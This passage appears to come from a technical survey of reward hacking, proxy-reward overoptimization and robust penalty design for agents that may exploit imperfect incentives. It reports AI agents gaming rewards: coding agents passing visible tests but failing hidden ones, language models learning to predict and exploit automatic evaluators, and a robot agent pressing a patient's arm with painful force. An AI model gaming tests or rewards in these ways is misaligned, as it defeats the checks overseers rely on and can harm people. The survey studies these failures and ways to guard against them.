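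The method of optimization mattered more than the size of the policy. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. A safe amount of optimization measured for one method therefore does not apply to the other.

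### Measurements on newer language models

The same curve has also appeared with *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments of the answers as the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

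Several studies from 2026 found that more capable models exploit their rewards less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then scored them on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores shrank as a model's score on a general knowledge test rose, but it did not reach zero even for the strongest. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models also hacked less, and a better reward helped larger models more. The lowest hacking rate in any setting was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with the better reward.

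Greater capability can make cheating easier or harder to deter. In the puzzle environment from the first section, a smaller penalty is enough to deter a model that solves more of the puzzles honestly, but a stronger model is also better at finding ways to cheat. In the hidden-test experiment, every agent could satisfy the visible tests, so greater ability mostly improved the honest work. In the traffic simulation, small networks had not found the exploit, but more capable ones did.

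*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a case of the second kind in language models. It probed whether a model could predict what an automatic evaluator would accept and identify ways to exploit it. In the paper's environment, models cheated visibly only above a certain size, and only once they did measurably well on these probes. In three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the version trained to follow instructions scored higher than the base version (0.82 versus 0.65 for Llama 3). Safety training seemed to keep some models from using this ability. A designer who looks only for cheating could therefore miss an ability that later training brings out.

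Making the reward model larger does not reliably help either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploits the reward. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but every model did poorly on at least one type of exploit. One with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs for a type called hedge stripping. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. Gao and colleagues had found that size helps when the training data and design stay the same, but the open models differ in both, which apparently mattered more than size.

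### Rewards that suit only one learner

A new agent may be built differently from the one the designer tested without being stronger or weaker. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a reward that succeeds with one learner works for another. In its small grid world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with a 10% chance at each step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true reward is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The proxy reward is a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers excluded rewards that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196 to test.

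They trained agents on every reward with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and ranked the rewards by the total true reward the agents collected during training. Then they changed the learning rate, which sets how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The first ranking barely predicted the second, even though the agents had the same actions, horizon and algorithm. Changing the discount factor instead gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

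Each score was an average of only ten runs, so some of the disagreement must be noise. The researchers therefore took the rewards with the largest differences and trained 1,000 more agents on each, and the differences remained. The scores also cover all of training, so a reward ranks low if agents learn slowly from it, even if they eventually behave well.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 hand-written rewards, and the correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. This was the most extreme gap, so chance had probably exaggerated it. In 30 further runs, the average with DDQN was likely between 95,000 and 183,000, and the average with A2C was likely below 59,000.

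The handwritten rewards came from a study of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, and the ten whose agents did best received a bonus. Participants tried about four rewards each. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier versions of the task, 15 (68%) had overfitted, defined in the study as having tried and dropped a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

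The study also found a more basic mistake, unrelated to the choice of learner. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward whose best plan was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most participants set rewards according to how good each situation was in itself. One gave the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty and a small positive reward to being hungry but not thirsty. An agent maximizing the total reward would stay at the water and drink forever. The reward that made a robot step back and forth near its goal had the same flaw. A stronger learner would find the bad plan more reliably.

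### Rewards that cannot train a fresh agent

A reward that worked for one agent can fail for a new agent trained with the same algorithm. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that learn from comparisons while an agent is training on them. A labeller compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward model updates, and the agent trains further. They then froze the finished reward and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

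For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the original agent better but the new agents worse, although both used the same algorithm. They think this happened because a well-trained original agent mostly produces good running, so the reward model gets few comparisons between bad running and slightly less bad running, which a new agent needs early in training.

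The cause was easier to see in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave parts of it a high reward by mistake. Some new agents headed there and earned almost nothing, while others did much better than the originals. Averaging five reward models trained on different samples of the data reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as its original. Extra training of the original agent did not worsen the results in the two-room world, so the two experiments may show different problems.

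Designers now give much of this work to language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. In each method, a language model writes several reward programs, trains an agent on each, and uses the results to revise the best one. A typical search trained 40 agents. Each group of tasks had one fixed learning algorithm, so that differences in score came from the rewards. The comparison therefore shows which methods find good rewards for a given learner, but not whether those rewards would work with another one.

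For two groups of tasks, the researchers chose a modest learner because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between rewards. So when a reward is roughly right, its details can matter less for a more capable agent.

The researchers tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly improved the results across tasks. Over five rounds of revision, the agents improved, but on most tasks the revised rewards stayed about as far from the original rewards that came with the tasks, or moved slightly further away. How close a reward was to the original also did not predict how well the agent scored. The search seems to find rewards that help this learner score well, but they are not necessarily better descriptions of the task.

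High scores did not always mean good behaviour. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained agents reached more than 75% of the maximum score, and the two human raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Another agent, meant to scratch a patient's itch, pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the researchers, but few people would dispute these examples.

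A designer can also check a reward without training anything, by comparing it with human judgment. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see how their weights scored pairs of recorded landings that an expert had compared, and six also saw a number for how often the weights agreed with the expert. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five practitioners' rewards. The groups were very small, and results varied widely within each. Practitioners who saw the number still adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The check cannot overfit to a learner because it does not involve one, but the study did not test the rewards on several different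 learners.

### Agents that learn over repeated rounds

An agent that learns by trial may not act as a best responder to the current penalty, even when it learns well, because it picks whatever action has earned the most so far, and that depends on past penalties too. Suppose the agent in the worked example faces no penalty for 100 rounds, and the designer then sets a penalty of 7.5. Each round, the agent takes the action that would have earned the most in total up to that point. In the first 100 rounds, the shortcut builds up a lead of 400 over honest work. After the change, honest work earns 9.25 per round and the shortcut 7.25, so the lead shrinks by 2 per round. The agent keeps taking the shortcut for another 200 rounds, and the designer loses 20 each time. At p = 5.56, honest work earns only 0.44 more per round and the delay is about 900 rounds. At p = 5.01, it is 50,000.

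After those 300 rounds, the agent has earned 2,850, exactly what honest work would have earned. Regret, the usual measure for trial learners, is how much more the agent would have earned by taking the best single action in hindsight every round, so this agent has none. Theorists often assume that an agent has low regret because well-known learning algorithms achieve it, but an agent that cheated every time can also satisfy that assumption.

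An agent can also settle on the shortcut by luck. Suppose it tries each action once and then sticks with the one that gave the highest reward. The detector misses 10% of shortcuts, and an undetected shortcut gives a reward of 14, more than any other action. The agent will then settle on the shortcut 10% of the time, however large the penalty is.

*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) studies a designer facing an agent that learns by trial over many rounds. It describes earlier work in which a seller exploits a buyer with a simple learning rule by varying the price over time, until the buyer pays more than the goods are worth to it. Low regret is a weak requirement for an agent that knows more than the designer, because such an agent can perform well below its ability and still meet it. The paper therefore uses a stricter measure, which requires the agent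 to use its information consistently whichever policy the designer picks.

Under this assumption, the designer can do nearly as well over time as with the best fixed policy. In each round, the designer forecasts the conditions and picks the policy that does best if the agent may choose any action within ε of its best payoff. A larger ε lowers the designer's payoff from the start. But the loss caused by the agent's remaining regret is proportional to 1/ε, so a smaller ε makes each of the agent's mistakes more harmful to the designer. Choosing a margin involves the same trade-off. The method also requires a policy that doesn't depend on the agent's past choices, because otherwise the agent could misbehave now to get a milder penalty later.

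### Stopping before the true reward falls

If too much optimization causes the damage, the designer could limit the optimization, but only when the designer also trains the agent. An employer cannot stop an employee from thinking more about the bonus scheme, and a security agency cannot limit how long an attacker studies its patrols.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training an agent on a proxy reward. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They generated small Markov decision processes with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and trained agents on each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs.

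Their explanation is geometric. A plan can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a plan earns more the further it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy first moves the plan straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, this raises the true reward as well. When the plan reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along the face, which may lower the true reward. Each additional face turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

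The stopping rule requires an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. At each stage, the designer measures how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance it moves. Training continues as long as

gain per unit of distance ≥ sin(θ) × the largest possible gain per unit.

The true reward's direction is at most θ degrees from the proxy's. The largest possible gain in the proxy comes from moving straight in the proxy's direction. If each step gains at least sin θ times that maximum, the agent's path is at most 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's direction. The path is then at most 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, so moving along it cannot lower the true reward. The agent may continue as long as each step gains at least half the maximum when θ is 30 degrees, or at least 87% of it when θ is 60 degrees.

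The rule prevented the fall in every run, but it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most of those rewards would have kept rising. The average loss was between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of environment, and it was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a decline is essential.

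The guarantee depends on θ: an overestimate only makes the agent stop too early, but with an underestimate the true reward may fall as much as it would with no rule at all. To know θ, the designer needs to know how wrong the proxy is. The designer could estimate this by having experts score some behaviour on the true reward, but the traffic proxies show how hard it is to judge a proxy from ordinary behaviour. In the example with the hidden shortcut, a cap of 10 tries would let the designer drop the penalty and get 9.70 instead of 9.5, but that gain is small compared with the loss if someone later trains the agent for longer.

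### Penalizing distance from a trusted policy

Training a language model usually includes a different kind of cap. The developer starts from a policy with acceptable behaviour and subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

maximize (average proxy reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting policy).

The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting policy, so its scores should be most accurate near that policy. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The designer still has to decide how far the policy can safely move. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this limit as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, since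 both the gold reward curve and its peak depend on that number.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a limit can fail. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Under the starting policy, the error is light-tailed if the probability of large errors falls at least exponentially with their size, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, and the true reward need not improve.

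The policy does this by cheating rarely but enormously. Suppose it gives an answer with an error of size t only once in t attempts. The average proxy reward then rises by about 1, whatever t is. If the starting policy gives such answers with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) × log((1/t) / q).

The table compares a heavy-tailed case, where q = 1/t², with a light-tailed one, where q = e^(−t).

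| Size of the error t | Share of answers that cheat | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.046 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0069 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the agent needs less and less KL divergence to get the same gain as its cheating becomes more extreme. The required divergence does not fall this way when the error is light-tailed, so a limit on KL divergence also limits what the agent can gain from errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

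The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist within any KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar result without the KL penalty, for an agent that picks at random among answers whose proxy reward exceeds a high threshold, though they leave open whether some other kind of limit would work. Capping the reward does prevent this failure, because rare cheating can then no longer earn an enormous reward.

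They also checked two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They searched for answers that the larger model would overrate and found some, but the language model would almost never produce them. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those models, but future reward models may have heavier tails.

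The assumption that errors are independent of the true reward is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues show that if the error were independent and normally distributed, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If the error and the true reward also had equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy would be a gain in true reward. In their experiments the gold reward fell after its peak, so the error was either not independent or not normally distributed, or both.

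Distance from a trusted policy can also be a poor sign of trouble. Pan and colleagues tested whether it could reveal agents that had begun to exploit a proxy. They took a small network with acceptable behaviour, measured how differently each new agent would act in the same situations, and flagged the agents that differed most. For the proxy that made cars stop on the ramp, the average difference ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one only 53% to 55% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Using the range of differences over a run raised this to 71%, but the same measure managed only 57% for the proxy that counted speed near the merge. No measure they tried worked well for all five proxies tested. A designer who penalized the average difference would therefore have had little protection against the stopped cars.

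## Robust bilevel optimization

Stopping rules and distance limits work only when the designer also trains the agent. A designer without that control can still allow for errors in the agent model while computing the penalty. The designer states a set of agents that the real one might be, then picks the penalty that does best against whichever agent in the set is worst for the designer. If U is the set and a(p, u) is what agent u does under penalty p, the designer picks

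p ≥ 0 to maximize the lowest value of D(a(p, u), p) over all agents u in U.

The designer is guaranteed at least this lowest value against any agent in the set. The penalty that does best against the worst agent is usually not the best one for the likeliest agent, and the value the designer loses against the likeliest agent by choosing it is called the price of robustness. The original calculation, which gave p = 5, used a set with a single agent that breaks ties in the designer's favor.

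### What the designer may be unsure about

The designer may not know the agent's payoffs exactly. Suppose that in the worked example shortcut A has a proxy reward between 13 and 15, and the detector fires on between 85% and 95% of shortcuts. The agent that is hardest to deter gets a reward of 15 and faces a detection rate of 85%. For this agent, honest work is at least as good as the shortcut when 10 − 0.1p ≥ 15 − 0.85p, or p ≥ 6.67. A penalty just above 6.67 guarantees the designer about 9.33, while a penalty of 5 could leave it with −20. If the original figures are right, the higher penalty reduces the designer's payoff by about 0.17. Kroer and colleagues put intervals of this kind around a poker opponent's evaluations.

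The shape of the set of agent types a designer plans for can matter as much as its size. Suppose the agent is one of two types and chooses among three actions. The first type values the actions at 10, 0 and 7, and the second at 0, 10 and 7, so neither would choose the third action. A type halfway between them values the actions at 5, 5 and 7 and does choose it. A designer who widens the set to include everything between the two types must therefore plan for a response that neither would give. In ordinary robust optimization, with only one decision-maker, this widening makes no difference. In their introduction to robust bilevel optimization, Beck and colleagues describe a problem where the shape of the set also affects how hard the computation is. The designer sets the size of a knapsack and the agent fills it. The problem is easy to solve with a finite list of possible payoffs for the agent,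 but NP-hard with some continuous sets, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow.

The designer may also be unsure of the agent's constraints, which determine what it can do. Suppose the designer knows about shortcut B but not whether the agent has the access needed to use it. A robust design must assume that the agent does. No penalty then makes honest work a best response, so the most the designer can guarantee is 0, by setting a penalty above 25 so that the agent does nothing. A penalty of 5.56 would give the designer 9.44 if shortcut B is unavailable and −20 if it is available. On average, this is better than the robust penalty unless the chance that B is available exceeds about 32%.

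Finally, the agent may fail to pick its best action even when the model has every payoff and constraint right. Beck and colleagues call this decision uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about data. A common uncertainty set contains all δ-optimal responses, meaning every action whose payoff to the agent is within δ of the best available.

### Whether the agent acts before or after it learns the facts

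When payoffs are uncertain, the agent may have to act before learning their true values, or it may learn them first. Beck and colleagues show with a small example that this timing can change the designer's best choice.

The designer picks a number x, and then the agent picks a number y. The designer wants x + y to be as small as possible, but must keep y no higher than x + 1 and 3x + y no lower than 3. For the values of x that matter here, the agent may pick any y from 0 to 2.5. The agent gains 0.1 for each unit of y, so it picks 2.5. The first limit then requires x to be at least 1.5, so the designer picks 1.5, and the total is 4.

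Now suppose the agent's gain per unit of y could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. An agent that must act before it learns the gain, and that guards against its worst case, plans for a loss of 0.4 per unit and picks y = 0. The designer then needs only 3x ≥ 3, so it picks x = 1, and the total is 1. An agent that learns the gain first picks y = 2.5 whenever the gain is positive. At x = 1 this breaks the designer's limit of y ≤ 2, so the designer has to go back to x = 1.5, and the total may again be 4.

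The worked example behaves in the same way if the detection rate for shortcuts lies between 85% and 95% and the other figures stay the same. An agent that does not know the rate and assumes the worst for itself expects 95%, so a penalty of 4 / 0.85 ≈ 4.71 deters it. An agent that can find out the rate will take the shortcut at that penalty when the rate is 85%, because the shortcut then yields 10 and honest work yields 9.53. Deterring this agent requires a penalty of 4 / 0.75 ≈ 5.33.

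### Limits that hold for every near-optimal response

Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, consider designers who must respect limits that depend on the agent's response. For example, an engineer's system may drift toward a resting state but stop before reaching it, so the design must meet its requirements in every state close to rest. Besançon and colleagues require a solution to respect the designer's limits for every response within δ of the agent's optimum, whereas an ordinary bilevel solution has to respect them only when the agent responds optimally. Their main model still calculates the designer's payoff by assuming that the agent chooses, among its best responses, the one that most favors the designer. A more cautious version protects the payoff as well.

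In their simplest example, the designer wants a number x to be as small as possible without going below 0. The agent picks y as large as it can, up to 1 + x/10, and the designer needs y to be at least 1 − x/10. With a perfect agent, x = 0 works because the agent picks y = 1. If the agent may fall short of its best by up to δ = 0.1, it could pick 0.9 at x = 0 and break the requirement. The designer then has to raise x to 0.5, where the agent's best choice is 1.05 and its lowest near-optimal choice is 0.95, which just meets the requirement.

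The requirement now applies to infinitely many responses, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Besançon and colleagues first consider an adversary who searches the near-optimal responses for the one that comes closest to breaking the limit. If that response stays within the limit, all the others do too. But the adversary's search is itself an optimization problem, nested inside the designer's.

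They remove the infinite family of requirements with duality, a standard tool that turns the adversary's search for the worst response into a search for a proof that no response is too bad. Suppose the designer needs 4y ≤ 11 + x, and the agent, which wants y to be small, may exceed its best value v by δ. Multiplying y ≤ v + δ by 4 gives 4y ≤ 4(v + δ), which holds for every near-optimal response. The designer can therefore replace the infinite family with the single requirement 4(v + δ) ≤ 11 + x. In larger problems, the proof combines many of the agent's constraints, each multiplied by its own weight, and the computer searches for the weights and the designer's best choice together.

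Besançon and colleagues then replace the agent's own optimization with conditions that only an optimal response satisfies, which leaves one problem instead of two. That problem contains products of unknown numbers, which software handles badly. When all the payoffs and constraints are linear, however, the possible weights form a shape with flat faces that does not depend on the designer's choice, and if any weights work, the weights at one of its corners also work. The method lists the corners in advance and requires at least one to work. Standard software for problems with yes-or-no variables can solve this version, while the version with products ran out of time or memory on all but the smallest test problems.

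Besançon and colleagues also checked how robust ordinary solutions are by solving 100 test problems in the usual way and then letting the agent deviate. In 57 of them, the smallest deviation they tried could break at least one of the designer's limits, and in 12 more a larger deviation could. They adapted the problems from a library of randomly generated ones, so these figures do not show how often real designs would fail.

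Robustness usually had little effect on the designer's payoff, but it left many problems without a solution. Of 1,000 small random problems, 366 had no robust solution at a tolerance of 0.01, 595 at a tolerance of 1, and 676 at a tolerance of 12. Some of the 366 may have had no solution even with a perfect agent. The largest tolerance at which a problem still has a solution is its radius of near-optimal feasibility.

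The robust problems also took much longer to solve than the ordinary ones. But in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020) prove that under fairly general conditions the robustness requirement does not move a problem into a harder complexity class. The adversary's problem is the agent's problem with a different objective and one more constraint, so a method that solves one can often solve the other.

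### Agents that use one of several known methods

A tolerance δ describes how far the agent may fall short, but sometimes the designer also knows something about how the agent goes wrong. *On Bilevel Optimization with Inexact Follower* (Zare, Prokopyev and Sauré, 2020) studies a designer who knows which exact and approximate methods the agent might use to solve its problem, but not which one it will use. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, in a survey of the field, describe three versions of the design. The most cautious plans for the method that is worst for the designer. A milder one ignores some of the most damaging methods, and a number Γ sets how many methods remain. The third needs a probability for each method and maximizes the designer's average payoff. Zare and colleagues tested these designs on 32 small defender-attacker problems, in which the attacker could use an exact method or either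 of two greedy methods, which take the most promising item at each step.

In the worked example, suppose the agent might be either a perfect best responder or the learner that tries each action once and sticks with the one that gave the highest reward. At a penalty just above 5, the best responder works honestly. The learner settles on honest work 81% of the time, on doing nothing 9% of the time and on the shortcut 10% of the time, which gives the designer about 5.7 on average. No other penalty guarantees the designer a higher average whichever agent it faces. A larger penalty would not make the learner settle on the shortcut less often, but a better detector would.

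The guarantee holds only for methods on the designer's list. An agent that uses another method may produce a worse outcome for the designer than any of them.

### The δ-robust solution

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, use the set of near-optimal responses to protect the designer's payoff. They study finite games in which the designer commits to a random mix of moves, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Under a commitment x, an action a is a δ-optimal response if

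agent's payoff from a > agent's best payoff − δ.

The designer's guaranteed payoff from a commitment x is the payoff it gets when the agent chooses the δ-optimal response that is worst for the designer. A δ-robust solution is a commitment with the highest guaranteed payoff.

Results on ordinary solutions suggest how useful this protection could be. *Pure or Unstable* proves that in almost every finite game where the best commitment involves real randomness, the agent has another best response to it that leaves the designer worse off. The designer can change the commitment slightly to break the tie, but an agent willing to give up a tiny amount of its own payoff can still choose the harmful response.

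Gan and colleagues prove that the strict inequality in the definition guarantees that a solution exists. In the worked example with δ = 0.2, a penalty of 5.25 puts shortcut A exactly 0.2 behind honest work, so the shortcut is not a δ-optimal response and 5.25 is the best penalty. If actions exactly δ behind also counted as δ-optimal, 5.25 would fail and every penalty slightly above it would succeed, so there would be no best one. The pessimistic problem lacked a solution for the same reason.

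The largest δ the designer can tolerate depends on how strongly it can steer the agent. For each of the agent's actions, some commitment gives that action its largest payoff lead over all the others. The smallest of these leads is the inducibility gap, Δ. In the worked example, the designer can put the shortcut ahead by 4 with no penalty, and can put doing nothing ahead by any amount with a large enough penalty. It can put honest work ahead by at most 0.44, at p = 5.56, so Δ is about 0.44.

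If δ is smaller than Δ, the designer can protect itself by mixing two commitments. One is the ordinary optimum, where the wanted action may be tied with a bad one. The other is a safe commitment, where the wanted action leads by at least Δ. The designer gives the safe commitment a weight of δ/Δ and the ordinary optimum the rest. The wanted action's lead is then at least

(1 − δ/Δ) × 0 + (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ,

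so it is the only δ-optimal response. The designer's payoff is a weighted average as well. The safe commitment might be worth nothing to the designer, but it cannot be worth less than 0, and the ordinary optimum is worth at most 1. The designer therefore loses at most δ/Δ compared with its payoff against a perfect, friendly agent.

Below Δ, the guaranteed payoff falls continuously as δ grows. From Δ onward it can drop suddenly, because the designer may no longer be able to rule out a harmful action. It never falls below what the designer could secure against an agent that might do anything. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which planning for such an agent and using the ordinary optimum both give a guaranteed payoff at least 0.25 lower than the δ-robust solution does, on a scale from 0 to 1.

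Computing a δ-robust solution is NP-hard in general, though the mixture just described is quick to compute when δ is below Δ. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to Markov decision processes, where their interior rewards come close to the best guarantee against δ-optimal plans. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) extends it to several agents who respond to one another as well as to the designer.

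### The robust penalty in the worked example

To keep shortcut A out of the δ-optimal set, honest work must lead it by δ, so 0.8p − 4 ≥ δ, or p ≥ 5 + 1.25δ. To keep doing nothing out, 1 − 0.1p ≥ δ, or p ≤ 10 − 10δ. The designer wants the lowest penalty that satisfies both conditions, which is 5 + 1.25δ, and its guaranteed payoff is

10 − 0.1 × (5 + 1.25δ) = 9.5 − δ/8.

The two conditions are compatible only up to δ = 5 / 11.25 ≈ 0.44. Beyond that, the set always contains either the shortcut or doing nothing. The designer can still exclude the shortcut with a large enough penalty, but the set then contains doing nothing, so the designer's guaranteed payoff drops from 9.44 to 0.

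Mixing the two commitments, with weight δ/Δ on the safe penalty of 5.56 and the rest on 5, gives the same answer, an average penalty of 5 + 1.25δ. The designer's payoffs range from −20 to 10, so at δ = 0.2 the general bound allows a loss of up to 13.5, or 45% of that range. The actual loss is 0.025, because the safe penalty lowers the designer's payoff by only 0.06 relative to the ordinary optimum.

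The table compares the best guarantee for each δ with the guarantees from three fixed penalties.

| δ | Best guarantee | Penalty that achieves it | Guarantee at p = 5 | Guarantee at p = 5.56 | Guarantee at p = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.49 | 5.13 | −20 | 9.44 | 9.25 |
| 0.2 | 9.48 | 5.25 | −20 | 9.44 | 9.25 |
| 0.4 | 9.45 | 5.5 | −20 | 9.44 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.63 or more | −20 | −20 | 0 |
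| 1 | 0 | 6.25 or more | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.75 or more | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The penalty of 5.56 ensures honest work over the widest range of errors, but the guarantee falls to −20 when errors are slightly beyond that range. With a penalty of 7.5, the guarantee drops to 0 at a smaller δ but stays there until δ passes 2, so a designer who is unsure of δ may prefer 7.5.

### Choosing δ

If the designer's estimate of each of the agent's payoffs may be off by up to ε, the agent's real best response can appear up to 2ε worse than another action, because its payoff may be underestimated by ε and the other's overestimated by ε. A δ of 2ε covers these errors. Gan and colleagues use this step when they estimate payoffs from samples, adding 2ε to the tolerance before solving. In the worked example, a penalty of 5.56 therefore allows for errors of up to 0.2 in every payoff at once.

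The designer also has to know whether δ limits each choice or only the average. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study agents that learn over many rounds and fall short by δ on average. Such an agent may occasionally make much larger mistakes, such as taking actions √δ worse than the best with probability √δ, so the designer's loss can be proportional to √δ instead of δ.

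The difference is large in the worked example. At a penalty of 5.0125, the robust choice for δ = 0.01, the shortcut is only 0.01 worse for the agent than honest work. An agent that falls short by 0.005 on average could take the shortcut half the time and leave the designer with a payoff of about −5.3. If the average shortfall may be as large as 0.01, the best penalty is about 6.4, and the designer's payoff can fall 0.40 below 9.5. Reducing the allowed average shortfall a hundredfold reduces this loss only tenfold, to about 0.04.

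No choice of δ protects against an action missing from the list, because the calculation compares only the listed actions. The largest δ that still guarantees honest work is 0.44, but at the robust penalty of 5.56, shortcut B is better for the agent than honest work by more than 3.4. With δ = 4, the designer would choose a penalty of 10 or more and expect to get at least 0. But at p = 10 the agent still takes shortcut B, and the designer loses 20.

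The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how wrong the agent model is, just as the stopping rule for training depended on knowing the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Watching the agent choose among actions with known payoffs gives some idea of δ, but only for that agent and those actions. A more capable agent will probably make smaller mistakes among the listed actions and find more actions that aren't listed. A δ measured on a weaker agent may therefore be larger than necessary and still not account for the unlisted actions, which are the main danger.

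The method also treats every response in the set alike. An agent that falls 0.4 short of its best once in a million choices counts the same as one that falls 0.4 short every time, so a designer who knows that large mistakes are rarer than small ones cannot use that knowledge.

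## Quantal-response penalties for agents that err at random

Quantal response is a decision rule under which an agent picks every listed action some of the time but picks actions with higher payoffs more often, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. A designer can use this rule to estimate how likely each action is, then choose the penalty that gives the designer the best average payoff.

### The logit rule

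Most work uses a version called the logit rule. Let U(a) be the agent's payoff from action a under the penalty in force. The agent then picks a with probability

exp(λ·U(a)) / (the sum of exp(λ·U(b)) over every listed action b),

where the rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the agent favours better-paid actions. Only differences in payoff matter. If one action pays 2 more than another and λ = 0.5, the agent picks it e^(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as often. At λ = 0 the agent picks every action equally often, so no penalty can influence it. As λ rises, the probability of the best-paid action approaches 1. In the limit of infinite λ the agent best-responds, though it still splits its choices evenly between actions that tie.

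Statisticians already used such rules to model choices from a list when McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought them into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In their version, every player errs and allows for the others' errors. As the errors shrink, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the size of the errors from experiments by finding the value that made the observed choices most probable. In a designer's problem, only the agent errs, because the designer can compute its own choice.

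*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent also follows the logit rule if it sees each payoff with a random error drawn from a particular distribution and picks whichever action looks best. Such an agent is more likely to misrank two actions when their payoffs are closer.

### Choosing a penalty against a noisy agent

The designer's payoff from a penalty p is now the average of what each action is worth to the designer, weighted by the action's probability under p. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, a penalty of 5 makes the agent's payoff 9.5 for both honest work and shortcut A, so the agent picks each 36% of the time and does nothing the other 28%. The designer's average payoff is −3.8.

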